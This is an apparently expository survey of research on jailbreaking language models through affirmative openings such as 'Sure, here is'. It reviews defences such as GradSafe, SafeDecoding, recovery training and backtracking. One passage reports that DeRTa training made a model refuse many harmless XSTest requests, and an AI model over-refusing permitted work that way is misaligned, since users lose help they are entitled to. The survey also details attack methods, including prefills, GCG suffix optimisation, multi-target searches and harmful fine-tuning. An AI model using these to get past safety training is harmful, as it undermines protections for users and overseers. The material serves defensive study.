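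According to *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025), the loss around harmless prompts is flat and close to 1, so small changes are unlikely to cause a refusal. The loss around malicious prompts differs considerably. To use invented numbers, a slight change to a harmless prompt might move its loss from 0.98 to 0.97, while the same change to a jailbreak might move it from 0.90 to 0.40. The jailbreak would pass the first check because the model would usually answer it, but fail the second because a slight change could easily cause a refusal.

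*Gradient Cuff* tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Base64 encoding and translation into languages with little training data. It reports better detection than existing defences and good performance on harmless prompts. Both models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The method depends on refusals and doesn't use "Sure". If it recognised refusals with a phrase list, it would miss any that were worded differently. A jailbreak could also get past both checks if the model answered it reliably and kept answering after small changes.

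### GradSafe: comparing gradients for "Sure"

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "Sure" to test a prompt before the model replies. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient of that reply's NLL with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient shows how training would have to change each parameter to make "Sure" more likely after that prompt. Xie and colleagues conjectured that the gradients for unsafe prompts would point in similar directions on certain parameters, because training the model to agree to any of these prompts would mean undoing the same safety training.

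To find those parameters, they used just two unsafe prompts and two safe ones. They divided the gradients for Llama-2-7B-Chat into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of a parameter matrix, and compared slices using cosine similarity:

cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖).

The similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (3, 1) has a similarity of 1 to (6, 2), even though (6, 2) is twice as long, and a similarity of 0 to (−1, 3).

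The reference for each slice was the average gradient of the two unsafe prompts. Xie and colleagues kept the slices where the average similarity to the reference was more than 1 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. Because similarity cannot exceed 1, the safe prompts' average similarity had to be negative on these slices. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference across the kept slices, and the program flags the prompt as unsafe if the score is above 0.25.

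Researchers tested GradSafe on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every unsafe prompt scores higher than every safe one. GradSafe reached 0.936 on XSTest and 0.755 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 trained on about 10,000 examples to detect unsafe content, reached 0.889 and 0.635. At the 0.25 threshold, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 67% of those in ToxicChat.

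Xie and colleagues also tried pairing the XSTest prompts with other replies:

| Reply paired with each prompt | AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| "Sure" | 0.936 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.914 |
| "I" | 0.687 |

A random ranking would score about 0.44, the share of XSTest prompts that are unsafe. "I" can begin either an answer or a refusal, and was much less useful than the others. "I'm sorry" did almost as well as "Sure", so the method seems to need a reply that clearly accepts or rejects the request, not necessarily one that accepts it.

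The AUPRC gap of 0.022 between "Sure" and "I'm sorry" is also smaller than the standard deviation of 0.042 that Xie and colleagues found when they picked the two unsafe reference prompts at random from a pool of ten. "Sure" was the only affirmative paired reply they tested, so they give no figures for "OK", "Yes" or "Here is".

GradSafe depends on the model's safety training. Its AUPRC dropped to 0.574 on the Llama 2 base model, which has none. This supports the explanation that the gradients reflect safety training, and it suggests that the method could fail on a model whose safety training is weak or has been removed. GradSafe also requires access to the model's parameters, so Xie and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-4.

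The GradSafe paper uses "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but the XSTest prompts are short questions without adversarial suffixes, so a high score on XSTest doesn't show that GradSafe would detect a GCG attack. The paper anticipates attacks designed to evade the detector but does not test any.

### Token Highlighter: which words lead to agreement

Token Highlighter, a 2025 defence, calculates a similar loss with a full sentence of agreement. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) gives the sentence as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." For a prompt *x* and this sentence *y*, the influence of token *i* is

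Influence(i) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to the embedding of token *i*.

GradSafe computes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, whereas Token Highlighter computes them with respect to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. A large gradient means that a small change to a token's embedding could greatly change the probability of the agreeing sentence. Token Highlighter selects the tokens with the largest gradients and shrinks their embeddings (soft removal) before passing the prompt to the model. The words stay in the prompt but have less effect on the reply.

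Suppose the tokens in a four-token prompt have influences of 0.2, 0.1, 3.0 and 0.4. If the program selects a quarter of the tokens, it shrinks only the third token's embedding. The measure has no sign, so a token that makes agreement less likely can also have a large influence, and the program would weaken it in the same way.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) compared its defence with Token Highlighter, set to select 25% of the tokens. Because this percentage is fixed, harmless prompts also lose some of their meaning. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried three strengths of soft removal and chose the one that brought the attack success rate closest to that of their own defence.

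These descriptions of Token Highlighter don't compare its affirmative sentence with any other, so they don't show how much the wording matters. The defence may miss an attack that leads to a harmful answer without making this sentence more likely. The prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues used against R2D2, which produced answers starting with "Step", might be one such attack. An attack that spreads its effect over a long prompt could also leave enough influential tokens untouched to work.

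### SafeDecoding: changing the opening as the model generates it

*SafeDecoding* (2024) adjusts the probabilities of the first tokens in a reply. It compares the original model's probabilities with those of an expert, a copy of the model with extra training in refusing harmful requests. It then raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the expert than under the original model, and lowers the probability of those that are less likely. After a harmful request, this usually makes "Sure" less likely and a refusal more likely.

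The reported attack success rates fell sharply on both models tested. AutoDAN generates readable jailbreak prompts automatically, and DeepInception hides the request inside nested fictional scenes.

| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
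| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Using an expert model as a classifier instead was much less effective. DeepInception still succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna.

*SafeDecoding* also reports an average harmfulness score from 1 to 5, which helps to check the success rates. Without a defence, Vicuna's replies to AutoDAN averaged 4.92. If the 12% counted as failures had all been harmless, with a score of 1, the average could have been at most 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52, so some of them must have been harmful. A refusal phrase list makes this error when a compliant reply includes a disclaimer. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's average scores were between 1.08 and 1.22 for all four attacks, so the low success rates in the table do not appear to come from the same error.

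SafeDecoding relies on the expert giving the openings of harmful answers lower probabilities than the original model does, rather than on a fixed list of words. If an attack produces an opening to which both models give the same probability, such as a neutral heading, SafeDecoding changes little. Once a harmful reply gets past the first few tokens, it continues as it would without the defence. A prefill could have the same effect by filling the positions where SafeDecoding would have acted.

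## Safety training that reached only the first tokens, and training to recover

Like SafeDecoding, ordinary safety training acted mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues showed this in June 2024 by comparing chat models, token by token, with the base models they came from. To fix this, they trained a model on replies that begin to comply and then refuse. Two other groups developed versions of the same idea that year.

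### How far the training reached

Lin and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in December 2023, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. As Qi and colleagues summarise it, an aligned model (one that has had this further training) differed less from its base model as the reply got longer. Lin and colleagues, who weren't studying safety, mainly wanted to know whether fine-tuning was necessary, since a few examples in the prompt might make a base model behave almost as well.

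Qi and colleagues measured the difference on harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Take a request *x* and a harmful answer *h*, and let *c* be the request plus the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence at position *k* is

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | c) × log [P_aligned(v | c) / P_base(v | c)],

summed over every token *v* that could come next. It is 0 if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they diverge.

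As an invented example, suppose only two tokens can start a reply. The aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.34. Later in the reply, the aligned model gives two other tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the base model gives each of them 0.5, so the divergence is only 0.005.

Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers to the 330 harmful instructions in their test set, HEx-PHI. They fed each answer to an aligned model and its base model and compared the two models' predictions at every position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model's next-token predictions were nearly the same as those of the base model, which had no refusal training.

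The KL divergence measures any change in the probabilities, including changes that affect only tone or formatting, so a low value is only indirect evidence of a safety problem. Qi and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour by prefilling the first *k* tokens of each harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero with no prefill to 42% after five tokens, 52% after ten and 57% after 40. Because the prefill fixes the opening, these figures measure how often the model continues a harmful answer that has already been started. *Beyond Surface Alignment* repeats the test with 100 other harmful requests and also finds that longer prefills succeed more often.

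The success rate hardly changed between 20 and 40 tokens. Even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, 43% of the replies did not get the judge's maximum score for harmfulness, which was the threshold for counting a success. Llama-2-7B-Chat could therefore sometimes recover, or at least answer badly. The phrase "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the training's effect lay, but some of the effect continued past that point.

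Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, also found that two Llama 3 models almost never refused attack prompts unless they did so immediately. In replies to 800 such prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a refusal word within the first five tokens 478 times and after the fifth token only twice. For the 70B version, the counts were 441 and two.

### One weakness behind several attacks

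Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the extreme case of a model that would never generate the first token of a harmful answer but would always complete the answer if that token appeared. Its elicitation probability would be 0 and its continuation rate 1. It would pass any test that only sent it requests, but an attacker who found a way to supply the token would get the harmful answer.

They argue that several attacks do this in different ways. A prefill inserts the harmful start directly. A GCG suffix makes "Sure, here is" more probable. A third attack needs no special prompt. The attacker generates replies under dozens of sampling settings, hoping that some will by chance not start with a refusal, and keeps the most harmful one. This attack succeeded on 55% of the HEx-PHI instructions with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

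Fine-tuning attacks change the model's weights. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

They then tested whether protecting those tokens would preserve the refusals. They ran the same kind of attack with an added constraint that discouraged changes in the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest.

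| Constraint during harmful fine-tuning | Attack success rate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% |
| Weak at every position | 86.2% |
| Strong at the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% |
| Strong at every position | 0.5% |

A strong constraint at every position was slightly safer, but it stopped the model from learning harmless tasks. After training on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% without the constraint. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually, and without this the 4.6% rose to 29.1%. Even so, this is better evidence that refusals depended on the first few tokens than the KL measurements are, because the researchers intervened on those tokens and compared the results.

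Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, and affirmative openings may be part of the reason. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat assigned high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" after ordinary requests. The responses in many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer, so the first training updates are large and make those openings less likely. They suggest that these updates also disrupt the refusals the model would produce in the same positions. When they trained the model to write database queries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates, but only to 14.9% after more than 600.

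Suffixes may exploit more than the weakness they share with prefills. If they worked only by getting the model past its first few tokens, a model that recovered reliably from prefills should also resist suffixes. Results from recovery training show that this is only partly true.

### Do training gradients favour the opening?

Qi and colleagues blamed shallow alignment on the training data, which rarely contains a reply that starts to comply and then refuses. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that training a model to predict one token after another gives early positions stronger gradients whatever the data contains, leaving later positions undertrained.

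They offer two reasons. An early token depends on a shorter context, so the training signal passes through fewer steps and weakens less. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the last token contributes only to its own term. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all work token by token, so on this account all three would produce shallow alignment.

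A direct test of this would measure the gradient at each position during safety training. Bach and colleagues define such a measure, but their main evidence comes from models that had already finished safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later. This extends Qi and colleagues' finding to a newer model but doesn't show what caused the drop.

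Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. After the first 15 tokens or so, they found about 35 of these in harmful contexts and 25 in harmless ones, and took them as a sign of incomplete training. This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because training that left the model's predictions unchanged would produce no base-favored tokens, so a high count could just as well mean that training had changed a lot. They also compared the Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, which may account for some of the differences.

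While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a reply, they used a program to lower the scores of tokens that its base model favoured more strongly, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. Safety training had evidently made the aligned model differ from its base model at later positions in a way that favoured refusal, and the program amplified that difference. The experiment doesn't show why the difference was weak to begin with.

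Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but only while fine-tuning was undoing a model's safety training. Both the gradients and the loss were much larger at the first few tokens. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient at any position, so the measurements also fit the simpler explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, that the model has little left to learn from a refusal after its opening words.

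The strong version of the gradient explanation is also hard to reconcile with the success of recovery training, which uses the same token-by-token loss. If later positions received too little signal to learn from, a few hundred examples of late refusals should not have made much difference.

### Examples that agree and then refuse

Anwar and colleagues raised the problem in April 2024, two months before Qi and colleagues' paper, in a research agenda titled *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They wrote that models lacked course-correction and proposed training them on replies that agree and then refuse.

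The example below is harmless and invented. A developer wants a model to keep the secret of a card trick, and someone asks how the trick works.

| Training method | What the model is given | What training makes more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusal training | The request | "I can't reveal how this trick works." |
| Recovery example | The request and "Sure, here is the secret. First, the" | "I can't reveal how this trick works." |
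| Backtracking | The request and "Sure, here is the secret. First, the" | A reset token, then "I can't reveal how this trick works." |
| Refusal at any position | The request and every possible beginning of the revealing answer | "Sorry" as the next word after each beginning |

All of these methods use the revealing text only as context and exclude it from the supervised loss, so training does not teach the model to produce it.

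Qi and colleagues made recovery examples from 256 harmful instructions. They paired each instruction with a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy of the same model. Half of the time, the refusal directly followed the instruction. Otherwise, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with the number chosen at random. The switch to the refusal was abrupt and could come mid-sentence.

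They mixed these with harmless requests *x*′ and the model's own original answers *y*′, so that it would not forget how to be useful. The loss was

L = 0.2 × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)].

The first term trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening, which ordinary refusal training does not. Suppose a model starts its reply to the card-trick request with "I" 90% of the time, but gives "I" a probability of only 0.0001 after "Sure, here is the secret. First, the". The loss on that word is 0.1 in the ordinary example and 9.2 in the recovery example, so the model has far more to learn from the recovery example.

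After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions, and all three attacks that don't change the model's weights became less effective.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill, 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
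| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The harmful answers in the training data came from a Llama model, and those in the prefill test came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two sets had no instructions in common either. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to stop after particular phrases.

The suffix figures are less impressive, although Qi and colleagues set a hard test by averaging the three most successful of ten GCG searches. Bach and colleagues retested the method and found that it cut GCG's success rate from 51.0% to 1.6%, averaged over all five of their runs. Their baseline had a standard deviation of 42.9 percentage points, so some of the searches must have failed even against the original model. An attacker would keep only the best suffix, so Qi and colleagues' 18% to 19% is the better guide to the remaining risk.

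Recovery training made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the training did not make the weights hard to tamper with. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

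### Backtracking with a reset token

A model trained on recovery examples leaves its false start in the reply. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to generate a special reset token when a reply becomes unsafe, then start again. The software running the model deletes everything up to and including that token before returning the reply, but the earlier text remains in the model's context while it writes the new version. In one printed example, the model wrote "Sure," and reset immediately, so the user would have seen only a request for clarification.

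The first stage of training was supervised. For a request *x* with a safe reply *y*⁺ and an unsafe reply *y*⁻, the loss was

L = −log P(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x).

The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe start, and the second is ordinary training on the safe reply. To choose each start, Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe reply at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the fragment unsafe. They wanted the model to stop early, but only after the reply had become unsafe.

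This stage had little effect by itself. On 1,033 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of its replies and Gemma-2-2B in 2.4%. The second stage used DPO. Some training pairs preferred a reply that began unsafely, reset and finished safely to one that was unsafe throughout. Others discouraged needless resets by preferring a plain safe reply to one that started safely, reset and became unsafe. After DPO, the reset rate was 49.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Gemma.

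The training data had 12,260 pairs for general usefulness and 1,367 for safety. An even mix had brought no meaningful gain in safety and had made the models considerably less helpful. Zhang and colleagues started from base models and compared the results with models they trained on the same data without resets. When harmful requests came with no attack, unsafe replies fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma. Llama Guard 2 chose the training fragments and also judged these replies, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

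| Attack | Llama, no resets | Llama, backtracking | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| GCG adapted to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

Without backtracking, a prefill was more effective than GCG on Llama. With backtracking, GCG succeeded about six times as often as the prefill, even though a prefill forces the model to start by agreeing and GCG can only try to elicit that start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the GCG suffix, which usually looks like gibberish, is unlike anything the model saw in training. If so, a suffix can interfere with recovery as well as produce the opening. Qi and colleagues' smaller improvement against GCG is consistent with this.

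The adapted version of GCG was designed to make the target phrase likely and the reset token unlikely at every position. It used about four times as much computation as standard GCG and worked about as well. AutoDAN's long, readable prompts worked better than either, even though Llama reset in 84.5% of its replies to them. Only 15.5% of the replies had no reset and 37.0% were harmful, so at least 21.5% of all the replies must have been harmful after a reset.

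Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot block the reset token or change its probability. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but someone running an open-weight model could do either.

Backtracking had mixed effects on usefulness. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations scored out of 10, Llama improved from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma dropped from 5.20 to 4.96. On the harmful requests, Llama users would have waited about one second longer for the first word that survived, and the model produced useful text about 12% more slowly. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this delay and kept safety at a similar level. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. The later method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) avoids the full restart by having the model name the type of violation and go back a chosen number of tokens.

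### Refusing at any position

Yuan and colleagues were concerned with requests that don't look harmful at first. In CodeAttack, for example, the model completes a computer program, and the harmful request emerges only as the code gets longer. There is little reason to refuse at the start, so the model has to be able to refuse later.

Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), has two parts. The first resembles Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, with a full refusal after a harmful start of random length. The second goes through the whole harmful answer and trains the model to say "sorry" as the next word at every position. For a harmful answer of *n* tokens, the loss is

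L = −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to n.

A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model 200 chances to learn to stop, while a recovery example gives it one. The researchers built the safety data from 3,000 harmful instructions, refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and harmful answers from a Llama model they had trained to be harmful. They added 60,000 ordinary examples to train the model to be useful.

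They tested both parts on Llama-3-70B and judged the replies by hand. Their CompletingAttack rewrites the request as a statement and removes the usual chat formatting, so that the model treats it as text to continue.

| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| With refusals after a harmful start | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
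| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| With both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Training on refusals that follow a harmful start helped a lot against CompletingAttack, the closest of the four attacks to a prefill, but not against CodeAttack or PAIR. *Beyond Surface Alignment* likewise describes Qi and colleagues' data as less effective against unseen attacks. Training at every position accounted for most of the improvement on CodeAttack. Yuan and colleagues trained another model with DPO on the same safe and harmful answers, and it did no better on CodeAttack than a model with ordinary safety training, so including harmful answers in training was not enough by itself.

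They ran GCG only on their smaller models because it takes so much compute, so the 70B results don't cover gibberish suffixes. They did test one unusual prefill on the 70B model. It apologised and refused, but then offered to answer anyway. They wanted to exploit the model's reliance on "sorry" by supplying the apology in advance. The model stayed safe on every request.

A model that can refuse at any point might give part of a harmful answer before it refuses. Yuan and colleagues checked this with a stricter measure that counted any harmful step as a failure but treated replies such as "Sure, here are the steps: Sorry" as safe. In almost all cases, the model stopped before giving any harmful steps.

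DeRTa barely changed the 70B model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary instructions, but it made the model far too cautious. On XSTest, the model's refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, the refusal rate on the remaining prompts fell to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added examples came from the same collection as the test, so the model may still refuse too many harmless requests of other kinds.

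## How "Sure, here is" lost its force

Yuan and colleagues and the other groups working on recovery retrained models for their experiments, but some models that companies released in 2024 broke off after agreeing without any extra training by researchers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had expected that once a model had said "Sure, here is", it "likely will continue" with the harmful content. The newer models often didn't continue, and some were also less likely to say "Sure" at all.

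### Failing before the phrase and failing after it

The fullest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran GCG on four open-weight models with the usual target, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They used 50 highly harmful requests and left out especially sensitive topics such as child abuse. Newer models are much stricter about some subjects than others, so a more varied set of requests would have made the results harder to compare.

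They sorted the failed attacks into three kinds:

- A direct refusal declines from the first words.
- An incomplete reply agrees and then stops, or agrees and then refuses.
- An unfaithful reply carries on at length without giving what the request asked for. One printed example answers a request about planting a bomb with joking advice on choosing and watering seeds. Another moves the request into a video game.

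With suffixes of 20 tokens, the results were:

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The success rates are similar, but the models failed to comply in different ways. Llama-2 usually refused straight away. Gemma-2 almost never did, and most of its replies failed to comply later on.

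The two-factor formula separates these cases. The table doesn't give the exact elicitation probability, because a reply that avoids a direct refusal can still start with something other than "Sure, here is". We can roughly estimate it as the share of replies that were not direct refusals, and the continuation rate as the share of those replies that succeeded.

| Model | Not refused directly | Success among those |
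| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 27.7% | 47% |
| Llama-3 | 54.4% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1 | 51.7% | 32% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.0% | 12% |

Zhu and colleagues call a target overconstrained if the model is unlikely to produce its fixed wording (a low elicitation probability), and misspecified if the model often gives a harmless reply even after producing it (a low continuation rate). Llama-2 mainly had the first problem, Gemma-2 had almost entirely the second, and the other two models had both.

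Longer suffixes give the search more tokens to adjust, so they should help most where the obstacle is getting the model to begin with "Sure, here is". With 40-token suffixes, the success rate doubled to 26.1% on Llama-2, but rose only to 16.4% on Llama-3 and fell to 9.5% on Gemma-2.

### Agreement that judges mistook for success

An automatic judge produced the figures in these tables, so they depend on its accuracy. Checked against Zhu and colleagues' 800 hand-labelled replies, two such judges were less accurate on a newer model. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of replies from Llama-2 but only 76.0% of those from Gemma-2. For StrongREJECT, the figures were 94.5% and 82.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers had built these judges around older models, which mostly either refused outright or complied.

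They therefore wrote their own judge, a prompt telling Llama-3.1-70B to check whether a reply is complete and faithful, and to give its reasoning before its verdict. The judge agreed with the human labels on 94.0% of Llama-2's replies and 86.0% of Gemma-2's. To stop it from refusing to read harmful text, they prefilled its reply with an affirmative phrase.

The judge still misclassified 14% of Gemma-2's replies, and GCG's measured success rate on that model was only 11.2%, so small differences between the Gemma-2 figures mean little. The high failure rate is better supported, because roughly 90% of the attacks on each of the four models also failed when the replies were labelled by hand.

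*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes similar replies. In one, the model restated the request, then apologised and refused. A judge that searches only the first 32 tokens or so for refusal phrases can miss this, so some of the early successes credited to "Sure" may have been refusals that came later in the reply. The judge can also mark a compliant reply as a refusal if the target phrase contains a word on its list. For example, if the request includes "illegally", a reply that restates it and then complies will match "illegal".

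### A lower loss did not mean more harmful answers

Zhou and colleagues tested GCG's assumption that the suffixes with the lowest loss work best. They ran the search for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured how often each one worked. The most successful suffix of the whole run did not have the lowest loss, and neither did the most successful one from the last step. The last-step result held whether they measured success with a list of refusal phrases or with the HarmBench classifier.

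They attribute it to what they call token shift. GCG averages the loss over all the tokens in the target phrase, so the average can be low even when the first token is very unlikely. Suppose the target has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1 and each later token a probability close to 1. With suffix B, it gives every token a probability of 0.794. In both cases, the whole phrase has a probability of about 0.1 and a total loss of about 2.3. But if the model always outputs the most likely token, it produces the phrase with suffix B and probably refuses with suffix A, because a token other than "Sure" is likely to come first.

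Their attack gives the early tokens more weight and adds a second loss term that makes common refusal phrases less likely. They reason that refusals are easier to target than harmful answers because refusals are more uniform.

Token shift affects whether the model starts with the target phrase. Zhu and colleagues found a separate problem with what it writes afterwards. As the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful replies replaced them, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They then prefilled the reply with "Sure, here is" and the restated request, so no suffix search was needed. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, so even a search that always produced this opening would have gained little. Zhou and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the two problems, because a suffix with a very low loss might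 fail either at "Sure" or after it.

Xiu, Yang and colleagues also observe in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) that generic affirmative targets often lead a model to repeat the phrase and then refuse. Their remark is about suffix attacks in general, so it supports the pattern but doesn't show how common it is on any one model.

However, Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, summarises a 2026 study in which prefilling the response with "Sure, here is" had a success rate of up to 77.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested. Differences in requests and judges could explain part of the gap, but the figure is too high to say that the phrase had stopped working on this model.

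### How likely "Sure, here is" was on each model

*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the standard target phrase after a plain harmful request, before any attack. A lower NLL means the model gave the phrase a higher probability.

| Model | Average NLL of "Sure, here is…" |
| --- | --- |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.79 |
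| Vicuna-7B | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.13 |

Zou and colleagues had fitted their transferable suffixes to Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models already most likely to open this way. Llama-3 was the least likely to do so.

Sun and colleagues then found that the two Llama models usually began their replies to harmless requests with a sentence about being happy to help. Changing the target to match this opening cut the NLL from 3.13 to 1.26 on Llama-3 and from 2.22 to 1.37 on Llama-2. They conclude that the standard target had made these models look harder to attack than they were.

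The averaging method may explain some of that drop. If 3.13 were the NLL of the whole phrase, Llama-3 would produce this exact phrase for roughly 4% of plain harmful requests, and Vicuna for about 41%. Those rates seem too high for a phrase that restates the entire request, so the figures are probably averages per token. A longer target can then get a lower average just by including predictable words. For instance, three tokens with invented NLLs of 6, 0.5 and 0.5 have an average of 2.33. Adding five tokens with an NLL of 0.1 each would lower the average to 0.94, even though the whole phrase would be slightly less likely.

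Zhu and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing only "Sure, here is" in the target with "Here is", because Llama-3 often starts its replies with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When they ran GCG again, the final losses were lower. In the text they report higher success rates too, but in the plot's caption they write that the rates "remain the same or improve slightly", which is the safer reading. Dropping "Sure" made the opening easier to elicit but had little effect on whether the model went on to comply.

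### Openings chosen for each model

Zhu and colleagues mainly proposed choosing a different target for each pair of model and request. They collected candidate openings from models without refusal training and favoured those with a low negative log-likelihood (NLL) and a high continuation rate. These aims often conflicted, because longer openings tended to have higher continuation rates but were harder to elicit.

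They also let the search aim for several openings at once. For a set of openings A, the loss becomes

L(s) = −log Σ P(a | x, s), summed over every opening *a* in A.

If a suffix gives two openings a probability of 0.3 each, for example, a search that targets both counts a 0.6 chance of success. A search with a single target would count only 0.3, even though either opening would suit the attacker.

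With 40-token suffixes, the success rates were:

| Model | "Sure, here is" | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 26.1% | 38.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3 | 16.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.5% | 53.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 9.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% |

The rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3 in the paper's abstract comes from a version of the attack in which GCG generates the entire prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request.

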